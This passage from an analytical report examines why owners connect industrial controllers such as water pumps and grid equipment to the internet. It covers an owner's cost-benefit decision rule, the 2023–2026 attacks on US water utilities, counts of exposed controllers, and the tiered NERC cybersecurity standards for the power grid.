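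For electricity, the Department of Energy's *Smart Grid Investment Grant Program Final Report* (2017) gives measurements from a $7.9 billion modernisation programme, which included $3.4 billion of federal money. The projects avoided nearly 14 million vehicle trips, but almost all were to read or check meters. Automation of the local grid, including remote switching, avoided only 197,000. Eight utilities saved $1.46 million in switching costs over three years, or about $61,000 each per year, which is small for a power company. Customers benefited more, because automated switching could cut the number who lost power in an outage by up to 55 percent.

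Staff shortages make the savings more valuable. EPA's *Interagency Water Workforce Working Group Report to Congress* (2024) warned that enough water workers would become eligible to retire within five to ten years to strain the country's ability to run its water systems. EPA was still discussing a possible widespread shortage with utilities in August 2026 (EPA 2026). If a town cannot hire a second operator at any reasonable wage, remote access is worth more than the hourly wages it saves. The shortage also leaves fewer people to secure the connection.

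Maintenance contracts also create connections. In July 2020 CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) listed outsourced instrumentation, control and maintenance among the reasons exposed equipment was becoming more common. They told owners to check their service contracts to find out which suppliers had remote links, which implies that some owners did not know. Contracts may also explain the gap in updates between building controllers and PLCs. Dodson and colleagues suggest that a building contractor often maintains the whole system and can test an update on it, while a contract for a PLC may cover only that device or process.

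In large plants, the data can be worth more than any saved trip. From the mid-1990s, factories linked their controllers to business software that tracked stocks, product quality and equipment use. Digital Bond estimated that this usually saved a large facility 3 to 8 percent of its costs, which would be $3 million to $8 million a year at a plant that costs $100 million a year to run. It also thought that most control systems could run safely without the office link, but that few plants could make money without it. These are one practitioner's estimates, but they help explain why owners put up with eleven connections.

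Remote work then gave owners another reason to connect controllers. CISA and the NSA named remote operations and a dispersed workforce as causes of growing exposure in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, but gave no counts to show how much each contributed. Dodson and colleagues found that the number of exposed controllers was already growing before March 2020, so the pandemic can at most have sped up an existing trend.

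### Equipment that arrives ready to connect

According to Dodson and colleagues, manufacturers usually advise owners to keep controllers off the internet, separate them from other networks if they must connect, and use strong passwords and access controls. But the same manufacturers sell controllers packaged with cellular modems. Many devices also arrive with their web page and industrial protocol switched on, and both use the same physical socket. The instructions for the web page often don't mention the protocol, so an owner can secure the page and still leave the controller open to commands.

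Separating the device costs money. A basic security appliance can cost as much as the controller it protects, and the owner generally needs one at each end of the link, plus someone who knows how to maintain them. Most controllers cannot enforce access control themselves, so the owner has to buy further equipment for that too. Even secure protocols often fail in practice. Dodson and colleagues cite a survey of reachable installations of one such protocol that found critical configuration errors in 92 percent of them.

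They conclude that some owners connect by mistake and some misunderstand the danger, while others may be making "a rational decision not to invest" in protection. They knew of no research that had asked owners directly, so they inferred this from prices, defaults and behaviour. Later evidence on budgets supports it. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Hinchman (2026) told Congress on behalf of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, that utilities can put legal requirements for clean water ahead of cybersecurity when allocating money and attention. Meanwhile, EPA (2024) promotes remote telemetry, alone or combined with real-time control, in a fact sheet for its clean-water loan fund. One government office may therefore warn a small utility about connected pumps while another offers to help finance them.

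### The owner's decision rule

This reasoning fits in one line. An owner connects when

S > p × L(own)

where S is the yearly saving after paying for the connection, p is the yearly probability that the connection leads to harm, and L(own) is what that harm would cost the owner. For society as a whole, the test is

S > p × (L(own) + L(others))

where L(others) is the loss to everyone else. Hinchman gives examples of such losses. Hospitals need water for patient care, and power stations need it for steam and cooling.

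In an example with invented figures, connecting one remote pumping station saves $8,000 a year through fewer visits, within the range of the suppliers' examples. The modem and service cost $2,000, so S is $6,000. A harmful intrusion would cost the utility $200,000 in repairs and overtime, and its neighbours $5 million in flooding, illness and lost business.

| Yearly probability of harm | Owner's expected loss | Everyone's expected loss | Does the owner connect? | Is it worthwhile for society? |
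|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200 | $5,200 | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| 1% | $2,000 | $52,000 | Yes | No |
| 5% | $10,000 | $260,000 | No | No |

The owner connects as long as the probability is below 3 percent, but connecting benefits society as a whole only when it is below about 0.12 percent. Between those two values, a sensible and well-informed owner still connects, which leaves everyone else worse off.

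The same problem affects spending on protection, at even lower probabilities. Suppose security equipment costs $1,500 a year and prevents nine out of ten harmful intrusions. At a probability of 0.1 percent, it reduces the owner's expected loss by only $180, so the owner does not buy it, even though it is worth buying for society as a whole because it reduces the total expected loss by $4,680. Everyone agrees here that the station should be connected, and they disagree only about who should pay to secure it.

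The rule leaves out some benefits to other people. Customers get their power back sooner when a utility finds a fault remotely, and the EPA researchers expected remote monitoring to improve water quality. Counting these benefits would make connection more attractive to society. A town that owns its waterworks also has some reason to care about L(others), because its residents drink the water and vote. But the department that saves on overtime seldom has to pay for the hospital's losses from its own budget.

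Liability law could align the two tests by making whoever is responsible pay for harm to others. At the 2011 hearing, Representative John Tierney asked why companies that install insecure systems should not bear the consequences. Phillip Bond, representing the technology industry, replied that a company should not be liable for harm caused by obeying a government rule. A witness from the security company Symantec thought the answer was "somewhere in the middle". The exchange was mainly about sellers of computer systems, but the same question applies to a utility that connects a pump.

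### Years of warnings without visible harm

An owner cannot look up p and has to guess it from experience and news. Researchers had warned since 2011 that someone might take control of exposed equipment, but by 2020 the large-scale attacks they feared had not happened. Dodson and colleagues looked for such attacks in several places.

*Using Global Honeypot Networks to Detect Targeted ICS Attacks* (Dodson, Vingaard and Beresford, 2020) reports about 80,000 interactions over 13 months with a network of 120 decoy controllers in 22 countries. Only nine interactions involved malicious use of an industrial protocol. Most of the rest were scans, many of them from known research projects.

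The team also searched more than 70 million posts on criminal forums and found fewer than 30 relevant discussions. They examined about 150,000 addresses a day that showed signs of infection by Mirai, malicious software that had taken over large numbers of routers and webcams. Fewer than 1 percent of those addresses also had an industrial device, and none of the infected machines was searching for industrial equipment.

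Criminals had good economic reasons not to attack industrial controllers. The largest group of exposed devices from a single maker numbered fewer than 10,000, compared with more than a billion household gadgets. Controllers have little computing power to steal and few valuable files to hold for ransom, and a criminal would have to spend thousands of dollars on test equipment. Tampering with an unfamiliar process can also have unpredictable effects, which makes discovery more likely.

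Nine malicious interactions across 120 decoys in 13 months comes to about seven per hundred decoys per year, which is above the invented owner's limit of 3 percent. This rate would be a poor estimate of p, because one attacker could be responsible for several of the nine and not every attempt would have damaged a real plant. Dodson and colleagues also caution against using decoys to measure how often targeted attacks occur. Still, the small number of incidents is better evidence that criminals lack interest in mass attacks than that any particular pump is safe.

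Owners had no decoys and saw only their own equipment. If the yearly probability of harm were 1 percent, an owner with one station would have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without an incident. With harm that rare, most owners who ignored a correct warning would have seen nothing go wrong, even when, as in the example above, the connection was not worth the risk to society.

### How far later attacks change the decision

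Dodson and colleagues predicted that attackers' interest would grow as manufacturers adopted common software and more powerful hardware. Much of the threat that was missing then has since come from politically motivated groups. In November 2023 hackers affiliated with Iran broke into systems at several organisations, including a Pennsylvania water system, where workers stopped pumping at one station and ran the system by hand. In April 2026 EPA, CISA and other agencies warned water utilities that such groups were again targeting equipment the utilities commonly use.

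These attacks should raise an owner's estimate of p. They should affect L(own) less, because most utilities can tolerate a few days of manual operation. Owners also cannot calculate the new probability precisely, because the full number of incidents is unknown, as Hinchman reports.

Ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until it pays, has caused more widespread losses. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) counts 3,300 industrial organisations affected in 2025 and reports a 49 percent increase in ransomware groups able to reach operational technology. Dragos sells protection against these attacks, but even if its numbers are right, not all of the attacks are evidence against putting a modem on a pump. In the cases that Dodson and colleagues reviewed up to 2020, ransomware stopped production by disabling ordinary Windows computers, without touching the controllers.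 The danger applies more to links between office and plant. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that remote-access equipment often sits close enough to production networks that an intruder in the office systems can disrupt operations with little resistance.

An owner who now thinks the risk is too high can also keep the connection but hide it from internet scans. CISA and the NSA recommended disconnecting equipment that does not need the internet and putting the rest behind an encrypted private link with a second login check. A pump behind such a link no longer appears in the scans, but an operator can still start it from home. Attacks may therefore lead many owners to switch from direct exposure to indirect connections without reducing remote control much.

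Full disconnection gets harder with time. The owner of a new station weighs the risk of connecting it against an expected saving. After ten years of weekly visits, an owner who disconnects may have to find and hire technicians to resume daily ones. If that cost $12,000 a year instead of the original $6,000, the hypothetical owner would accept a 6 percent yearly chance of harm before disconnecting, twice the level that would have kept them from connecting at the start.

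## US water utilities: few binding rules and repeated attacks

Small American water utilities have strong reasons to connect their pumps to networks and almost no legal duty to protect those connections. They have suffered repeated attacks since 2023, and federal agencies have repeatedly told them to take their controllers off the public internet. Counts of exposed controllers before and after those warnings give a rough idea of how quickly owners withdraw access when no rule requires it. Between April and July 2026, the number of exposed American controllers made by Rockwell Automation, a large manufacturer, fell by about a quarter, but it is unclear how much of the drop resulted from owners' actions.

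### Fifty thousand small systems

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, which supply people where they live, and about four in five of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. Wastewater plants and other drinking-water suppliers bring the total to roughly 150,000 providers. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) describes most of them as small organisations that have tiny budgets and price-sensitive customers, and rarely have the expertise for even basic security. Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators for its water and wastewater, one of whom told NPR that it was scary to be "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

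Some operators avoid internet-connected equipment. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he loves technology but leaves such equipment out of his system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise.

### The rule EPA withdrew

Until 2023, federal policy on water cybersecurity consisted mostly of voluntary guidance. A 2018 law required systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their control systems, and certify to EPA that they had done so. But the law set no minimum standard, utilities kept the assessments to themselves, and four in five community systems were too small to be covered.

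In March 2023 EPA tried to use its existing powers to require cybersecurity checks at water utilities. State inspectors visit each community system, usually every three years, for a sanitary survey of its wells, treatment, pumps and storage tanks. EPA told the states in a memorandum that a system's equipment and operation included its operational technology. Inspectors would therefore have to consider cybersecurity, and utilities would have to fix any significant deficiencies the inspectors found.

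Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court that April, joined by two trade bodies, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association. The challengers argued that EPA had created a new legal duty without the public comment required for a new rule, and that Congress had already chosen a lighter approach in 2018. They also objected to the cost for small systems and doubted that sanitary inspectors could judge computer security. The court suspended the memorandum in July and EPA withdrew it in October, so the judges never decided whether the agency had the power it claimed.

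Doubts about the inspectors were reasonable, since someone trained to examine wells could easily overlook a modem that the utility itself had forgotten. Still, the memorandum would have sent a person with some authority to nearly every system in the country. On a three-year cycle, inspectors would have finished most of the first round by March 2026, when a new campaign against American controllers began.

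### Aliquippa and Muleshoe

About six weeks after EPA withdrew the memorandum, intruders took over a controller at the municipal water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and workers had to run equipment by hand. The controller, made by the Israeli company Unitronics, displayed an anti-Israel message. Federal agencies attributed the attack to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The same campaign compromised at least 75 Unitronics devices, according to Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs*. That count doesn't measure how many other owners of exposed Unitronics controllers disconnected them afterwards.

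In January 2024 a water tank overflowed in Muleshoe, Texas, a town of about 5,000 people, until staff took manual control. A pro-Russian group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn claimed responsibility and posted a video of the tampering. The US Treasury sanctioned two of the group's members that July.

The drinking water stayed safe in both towns, so operators elsewhere had little reason to expect an attack to cause more than some lost water and a few days of manual work.

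### The attacks of 2026

In April 2026 the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, Department of Energy (DOE) and CNMF, a military cyber unit, attributed another campaign to groups affiliated with Iran. Their advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), describes disruption in several sectors, including false readings on operators' screens. The intruders had been targeting exposed Rockwell controllers, sold under the Allen-Bradley brand, since at least March. The agencies' 22 July update added equipment from Siemens and Schneider Electric, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*.

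The largest wave of attacks on water systems began four days later. In Braham, Minnesota, the treatment plant's pump stopped, and the city asked its about 1,700 residents to conserve water while it drew on a storage tank. Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by controlling the pump manually. In Plymouth, Minnesota, the attack affected two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, all with cellular connections, according to the security company Forescout. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, briefly declared a state of emergency. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, advised residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed overnight.

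The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice of 30 July, lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects of the attacks. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. At least one organisation also found unexplained differences in its controllers' programs at several sites.

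The scale of the attacks is uncertain. The notice refers to incidents in at least seven states. Forescout and some news outlets attribute a figure of 12 states to the notice, but Tenable traces that number to an ABC News report. In August CISA said it had seen malicious activity against "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the sector, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Other headlines reported this as 100 utilities, but the number of utilities would be lower if CISA was counting sites or devices, since Plymouth alone had 16 affected sites. It was probably still above 30, because Minnesota officials reported attacks on more than 30 community systems in their state.

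Accounts of the severity also differ. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. But CISA's alert of 30 July, which appears in Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*, mentions boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". The two statements can both be true only if "significant" means something like unsafe water or a long outage. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin he could not recall so many simultaneous targets with operational effects.

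Officials have not formally said who carried out the July attacks. Many people suspect Iran, partly because of the April campaign. According to TechRadar, a leaked memo from WaterISAC, the water sector's security information service, relays a state intelligence centre's assessment that Iranian-affiliated hackers were responsible. An anonymous expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the activity to the Revolutionary Guard. But the FBI and EPA notice names nobody, and Forescout found no confirmed link between the July attacks and the campaign in the April advisory. Iranian involvement is confirmed for Aliquippa and the April campaign but only suspected for July.

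CISA's count also gives a rough estimate of p, the yearly probability of harm in the owner's decision rule. If 100 of 150,000 providers were targets, the probability for an average provider was below 0.1 percent. But the attackers targeted exposed controllers, and Censys found between 2,945 and 3,891 exposed Rockwell hosts in the country that spring and summer. Dividing 100 by those totals gives 2.6 to 3.4 percent in one month, about the same as the 3 percent a year at which the hypothetical owner of a pumping station would decide not to connect. This calculation is crude, since many Rockwell controllers belong to other industries and not every attempt caused harm. Still, it suggests that a manager who relies on the average risk for water utilities will badly underestimate the risk for a utility with an exposed pump.

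### How many controllers came offline

Censys and Forescout each published repeated counts of exposed Rockwell controllers during 2026. Censys ran the same search each time with its own scanner and published the second count in its *CISA Alert*. Forescout used Shodan, and its series goes back to 2020.

| Scanner and area | Earlier count | Later count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, worldwide | 5,219 (7 April 2026) | 4,148 (30 July 2026) | −21% |
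| Censys, United States | 3,891 (7 April 2026) | 2,945 (30 July 2026) | −24% |
| Censys, all other countries | 1,328 (7 April 2026) | 1,203 (30 July 2026) | −9% |
| Shodan, worldwide | 7,814 (March 2020) | 4,169 (June 2026) | −47% |
| Shodan, worldwide | 4,169 (June 2026) | 4,407 (3 August 2026) | +6% |

Censys and Forescout use different scanners, so comparing one's count with the other's is not a reliable way to measure change over time. Forescout's count of 4,407 hosts in August was 16 percent below Censys's 5,219 in April, but it was 259 above the 4,148 that Censys had found just four days earlier, on 30 July. That increase is not good evidence that owners connected more controllers in the week after the attacks.

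The number of hosts found also depends on the search terms. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, searched Shodan by product description around the beginning of August and found 1,610 American hosts, while Forescout searched by manufacturer and found 2,844.

Two counts by Censys are the best evidence that owners responded to a warning. The first dates from the day of the April advisory, and 114 days later Censys found 946 fewer exposed hosts in the United States. The advisory addressed American owners, and exposure fell 24 percent in the United States, compared with 9 percent elsewhere. If a change in the scanner had caused the whole decline, exposure in other countries would probably have fallen by closer to 24 percent.

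Cheek is more cautious and argues that two snapshots cannot distinguish controllers that owners disconnected from those whose modems happened to be offline. Cheek found 1,512 American controllers in a single collection, after removing likely decoys, and 2,810 in a month of collections. Very few had changed address, so the difference came mainly from links that drop out and return. At least three-quarters of the worldwide fall in Censys's count was on mobile networks, where such links are common. The mobile carriers Verizon and AT&T accounted for 3,257 hosts in April, but only about 2,450 in July even with T-Mobile included.

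But intermittent links seem unlikely to explain the whole drop. In a population of thousands, some modems should come back as others drop out, and Cheek found that the population changed by only about 1 percent from one day to the next. A change in how a carrier handles incoming traffic could hide many controllers at once without any decision by their owners. The July count also came after the attacks had begun, and the intruders had cut off some controllers by changing their addresses. There were only about 100 known targets, so those address changes could account for only a small part of the 946.

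The number of hosts is also a poor measure of owners' decisions. Cheek took a sample of 434 American hosts and combined neighbouring addresses that probably belonged to one site, which left 285 groups. One group had 19 hosts. If the owner of that site switched to a private link, that one decision would lower the count by 19. At the same ratio of hosts to groups, the 2,945 American hosts counted in July would represent about 1,900 installations.

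In Forescout's longer series, the count fell more slowly, by 47 percent in a little over six years, or about 10 percent a year. Rockwell publicly told customers to keep controllers off the internet in September 2018, May 2024 and March 2026, and federal agencies gave similar advice several times in the same period. The start and end figures are not enough to tell which warning, if any, had an effect, and some of the decline may come from owners scrapping old equipment. After the June low, the count rose slightly despite the July update to the federal advisory and the first week of attacks.

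The effect of a warning therefore plausibly ranges from almost nothing to a net fall of about a quarter in four months. Even the upper figure may overstate how much remote control the owners gave up, since some probably switched to indirect connections.

### Why owners are slow to disconnect

Some owners may not know that the warnings apply to them. CISA said in its July alert that operators, vendors or system integrators (contractors who assemble control systems) may have installed cellular modems that nobody documented. According to Cheek's analysis, 1,503 of the 4,131 hosts in Censys's July data were running the management software of two common brands of cellular modem, with the controller behind the modem. A utility that checks its equipment list will miss an undocumented modem, and one that checks from outside while the link is down will wrongly conclude that it is safe.

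This explanation fits the evidence well. It accounts for owners who do nothing after repeated warnings, even though most presumably do not want strangers to be able to stop their pumps. It also fits the much better response EPA and Censys got when they traced the owners of exposed water-control screens and had them contacted individually.

A contractor's poor decision can expose water systems in many towns. The FBI and EPA found that third parties had supplied similar network setups to several victims, which may have let attackers reuse a successful attack on other customers. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* therefore advised utilities to contact their integrators and service providers instead of waiting to hear from them. Contractors are also targets. In August, attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control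 systems to water utilities. A profit-motivated ransomware group claimed that breach, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, and it appears to be separate from the July attacks.

The same arrangement could make removal faster, since a contractor can fix all its customers' connections by changing its standard design. It also matters for forecasts about AI agents. Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, is helping to set up a centre that would support small utilities through the companies that already manage their security. His group is also working with Vanderbilt University on a project, funded by the US military research agency DARPA, to train AI agents that defend water systems' operational technology in real time. McLaughlin does not say whether those agents could send commands to a controller. If they reach utilities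 through contractors, one company's choice of access level could apply to hundreds of towns whose own staff never considered it.

Utilities themselves tend to blame a lack of money. AWWA wrote to congressional leaders in August that water utilities were "historically under-resourced" compared with other critical infrastructure (AWWA, 2026). They certainly lack resources for replacing old controllers. Mike Searight, formerly chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that a manufacturer may have to certify a software fix, that installing it may mean shutting down the plant, and that sometimes no fix exists.

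But disconnecting a modem or changing a default password requires none of that. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the missing protections were basic controls that people had known about for decades. The larger expense comes afterwards, when the utility has to pay for site visits or a secure gateway. Lack of money therefore better explains why a utility keeps remote access than why it leaves that access open to strangers. A shortage of staff with the time and knowledge to secure it seems a better explanation for the open access.

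Lack of enforcement makes all these problems worse. No federal inspector checks whether a utility has looked for unknown modems, and a utility that ignores an advisory faces no penalty. Binding inspections might have found many of the connections, but EPA withdrew its memorandum before it could produce any evidence of how much difference they would make in the water sector. With only warnings in place, Forescout's count took more than six years to fall by nearly half.

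### Proposals since the July attacks

When the attacks began, Congress was already considering a water resources bill that would let utilities use several federal programmes to pay for cybersecurity. The Senate's environment committee unanimously approved it in July. One of the programmes, a $25 million-a-year resilience programme, had previously covered only natural hazards, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026). The bill would not require utilities to improve their security.

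The *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*, which Democratic Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 7 August, would go further by letting EPA assess utilities' security and order them to correct serious weaknesses. Large systems would have to evaluate their own cyber risks. EPA would write tiered standards with more flexibility for small systems, and capable states could take over enforcement. Schiff's office argues that EPA has a legal duty to lead on water security but lacks the authority. The bill would grant that authority by statute, which would answer the main legal objection to the 2023 memorandum.

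The bill would only partly address the objection about cost. Wastewater Digest's *Water Cyber Shield Act targets cybersecurity gaps in water sector* reports that it would authorise another $300 million a year for federal water loan funds. Divided equally among 150,000 providers, that is $2,000 each per year, which might pay for a secure connection at one site but not for anyone to maintain it.

The bill went to the same environment committee. Its Republican chair, Shelley Moore Capito, called the attacks "frightening" but told Willson that the answer was more resources. Efforts to set minimum standards have stalled for most of two decades because lawmakers have not wanted to burden the smallest systems. Lee doubts that another attack will change this without leadership from senior officials, who would have to persuade people to pay slightly higher water and electricity bills.

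Federal agencies have meanwhile limited themselves to advice. CISA published guidance on 21 August to help utilities find their exposed equipment, and EPA offers technical assistance. State officials told McLaughlin that they still cannot see into many local systems and that small utilities lack the money and expertise to defend themselves. California's emergency services office said that cuts to the federal cybersecurity workforce had weakened the help available.

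A few states have adopted or proposed binding cybersecurity rules. New Jersey has required many of its water suppliers to have a cybersecurity programme since 2017, and New York proposed rules in 2025. New Jersey still had outages in July 2026, but judging whether its requirement reduced exposure would take a count of exposed controllers from before and after it took effect.

AWWA helped to defeat the 2023 memorandum, but since 2024 it has supported a bill to create an industry-led body that would write binding cybersecurity requirements for water utilities under EPA's oversight. The arrangement is modelled on the system that already governs the North American power grid.

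## The North American power grid: mandatory standards with thresholds

Unlike the water sector, the power grid has binding cybersecurity standards. Owners of large power stations and high-voltage lines in the United States have had to meet them since 2008, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure* (2011). The standards let owners connect control equipment to outside networks, with stricter conditions for equipment that is more important to the grid. Owners responded partly by adding protection and partly by keeping equipment out of the stricter categories. Most of the grid's control equipment now falls outside those categories, and remote access to it is spreading.

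### Who writes and enforces the standards

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards apply to the bulk electric system, which is roughly the large generators and the lines and substations that carry power at 100 kilovolts or more. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve each one before it takes effect. NERC enforces them under FERC's supervision, though FERC can also enforce them on its own. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) puts the number of American organisations subject to the standards at about 1,673.

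ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025) lists 14 standards, on subjects from staff training to recovery plans. NERC and FERC staff audit owners periodically and judge compliance from the owners' own documents. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation per day, according to L-com's *NERC CIP OT Compliance Checklist*, a page from an equipment supplier.

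Fines change the owner's decision about protection. In the earlier pumping-station example, the owner would not pay $1,500 a year for security equipment that reduced its own expected loss by only $180. With audits and fines, the owner buys the equipment when

C < R + q × F

where C is the yearly cost of protection, R is the reduction in the owner's own expected loss, q is the yearly probability that an auditor finds the protection missing, and F is the fine. Suppose F is $100,000 and q is 2 percent. The expected fine is then $2,000 a year, so the owner buys the equipment. For equipment that the standards don't cover, q is zero and the owner is back where it started. An owner can therefore avoid the fine by adding protection or by getting the equipment classified as something the rule doesn't apply to.

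### The missing critical assets of 2009

At first, each company designed its own method of assessing risk and used it to list its critical assets, the facilities whose loss or damage would affect the reliability of the grid. It then listed the computers and controllers that those facilities depended on. The listed equipment had to meet the standards in full and everything else was exempt, as NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) explains.

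In April 2009, Michael Assante, then NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry about the results of a survey covering the second half of 2008 (Assante 2009, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*). Only 31 percent of unaffiliated companies said they had a critical asset, and 23 percent said they had a critical cyber asset, meaning a computer or controller that a critical asset needed. Among companies that owned or operated generators, 29 percent reported a critical asset, as did fewer than 63 percent of transmission line owners.

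Assante did not object to the overall figure, because most small companies own nothing the grid depends on. The generation and transmission figures worried him more. He suspected that many companies had assumed nothing was critical and then added items to the list, and he suggested they instead assume everything was critical until shown otherwise. NERC would also check whether 73 percent of the companies in two large groups could really own nothing that mattered to the grid's reliability.

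Short lists had a legitimate engineering basis. Engineers design the grid to survive the loss of any single large component, so almost every component looks dispensable when considered alone. Assante replied that an intruder could misuse all the protective devices in one or several substations at once, which a planner who considers one failure at a time would miss.

FERC (2009) cautioned that the survey gave a company with one small generator the same weight as a company with dozens of large ones, so it did not show how much generating capacity the 29 percent owned. If those companies owned 80 percent of the capacity, the gap would be much smaller than it looked. FERC also noted that the declared assets might be only part of what those companies owned. The companies answered before July 2009, when compliance audits on this standard were due to begin. The survey is decent evidence that owners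 used their discretion to keep lists short, but it does not show how much of the grid went unprotected.

NERC published a non-binding guideline on identifying critical assets that November. In December, its *CIP Compliance Process Bulletin* (2009) told companies not to wait for the next version of the standards before reviewing their lists.

### Fixed thresholds replace self-declaration

FERC approved a different approach, version 5, in 2013. Owners must now use common criteria to rate every control system in the bulk electric system as high, medium or low impact. NERC says this extended the standards from a small number of declared assets to "literally millions" of devices.

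| Rating | Typical equipment | Conditions on remote access |
|---|---|---|
| High | Control centres that command a large part of the grid | Connections pass through a controlled perimeter, and people who log in remotely need a second form of identification |
| Medium | Systems that can trip 1,500 megawatts or more of generation, substations with 500-kilovolt lines or many connecting lines, smaller control centres | Much the same as for high |
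| Low | Everything else in the bulk electric system | Only necessary traffic may enter or leave the site, and newly approved rules add login checks |

The 1,500-megawatt threshold is about the average reserve that grid operators must hold to cover a sudden loss of generation. It applies to the generation a control system can switch off within 15 minutes, not to the size of the plant. If a plant has two 800-megawatt units on one control network, a fault or an intruder on that network could stop both units and cut 1,600 megawatts, so the shared system is rated medium. If the owner splits the network in two, each half controls only 800 megawatts and is rated low.

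According to NERC, many owners who found shared systems like this separated them. NERC rightly presents this as a benefit, because a problem on one network no longer stops both units. But the change also takes both systems out of the medium tier and its stricter requirements, even though an outside contractor with access to both networks could still trip both units.

### Serial links and the cost of compliance

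The standards also gave owners a reason to avoid modern communications. Many of the remote-access requirements apply only to connections that use internet-type protocols, which the standards call routable. These protocols give each message a destination address so that networks can forward it almost anywhere, whereas a serial link carries messages along a fixed line between two devices. NERC's *Summary Response to Comments* (2025) confirms that a serial link does not require an electronic security perimeter, and NERC's *CIP-003-7 Supplemental Material* shows a low-impact site with a serial link that needs no electronic access controls.

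An article from the trade outlet Municipal Information Network reports that many utilities limited their compliance tasks by choosing not to convert their substations to internet-type communications, even though conversion might have improved operations. The compliance consultant Alrich (2016) was sure that most substation communications were still serial. Neither source gives a count, and old equipment that still worked must explain part of the pattern. An owner who went back from a routable link to a serial one would also have fewer compliance tasks, but this evidence is about owners who never converted.

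The serial exemption is still a useful case for forecasting because owners turned down a more capable connection. They seem to have done so because the paperwork and equipment that came with a routable connection made it more expensive. Warnings about danger, by comparison, had done little to stop water utilities from connecting pumps.

A serial link makes it harder for a stranger on the internet to reach the substation, and Alrich had never heard of a successful attack on such a link outside a researcher's demonstration. But it isn't an air gap, because the control centre at the other end can still open a breaker, and so can any software the owner allows to send commands from there. The Municipal Information Network article also says that utilities without modern links cannot see which vulnerable or unapproved devices are in their substations.

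### What falls below the thresholds

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) concluded that most of the control equipment in the bulk power system now falls outside the high and medium tiers. The share inside those tiers has been shrinking for the past decade. Many small wind and solar farms are replacing a few large power stations, and a company with dozens of scattered sites has more reason to run them remotely than a company with one big plant and a staffed control room.

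The best available figure on access comes from a 2019 NERC study, which found that more than half of all generation sites allowed third parties electronic access, according to NERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring Feasibility Study Report* (2024). The roadmap adds that nearly all new generation may have remote access, sometimes through outside companies not registered with NERC, which therefore have no direct duties under the standards.

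Unlike the counts from internet-wide scans, the 2019 figure is a proportion. Eleven years after the standards became mandatory, more than half of generation sites gave an outside company electronic access. The figure includes indirect connections and does not separate suppliers who could only read data from those with write access, so it is an upper limit on the share of sites that let a third party control equipment at that time.

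The standards do not cover local distribution networks or most substations below 100 kilovolts. They also exclude electric-vehicle chargers and the companies that pool many small batteries or generators and operate them as a group, though NERC expects the effect of both on the grid to grow. Small solar installations fall below the thresholds, even when their manufacturer can control them remotely.

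In its 2022 review, NERC considered whether the thresholds were too high. It found that each low-impact system was of low importance by itself and recommended leaving the criteria alone. The danger came from access to many sites at once. Most low-impact generation is at sites smaller than 500 megawatts, but four 400-megawatt plants add up to 1,600, which is above the threshold for a single shared system. A supplier with write access to all four could cause a medium-sized problem using only controls rated low. Assante had made much the same point about simultaneous misuse 13 years earlier.

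### New rules for low-impact sites

The 2022 review also found that the standards required people to prove who they were when they dialled in to a low-impact site over a telephone line, but not when they connected over a routable network. Owners had to limit traffic to what was necessary, but they could comply without checking who was sending it.

FERC has since approved two revisions. The first, approved in March 2023, covers suppliers' remote access (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems*, 2023), and owners had to implement it in 2026. NERC had recommended that owners be able to tell when a supplier is connected and cut the connection if necessary. The second revision, CIP-003-11, requires owners to authenticate all remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic to or from low-impact sites. NERC submitted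 it in December 2024, and FERC approved it in March 2026, 41 months after the review recommended these controls.

Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that the new standard requires owners to detect intruders but sets no deadline for responding. FERC acknowledged the concern but declined to add a requirement, partly because owners must already have a plan for responding to incidents. CIP-003-11 also suggests a second form of identification but doesn't require it, and NERC's roadmap recommends making it mandatory.

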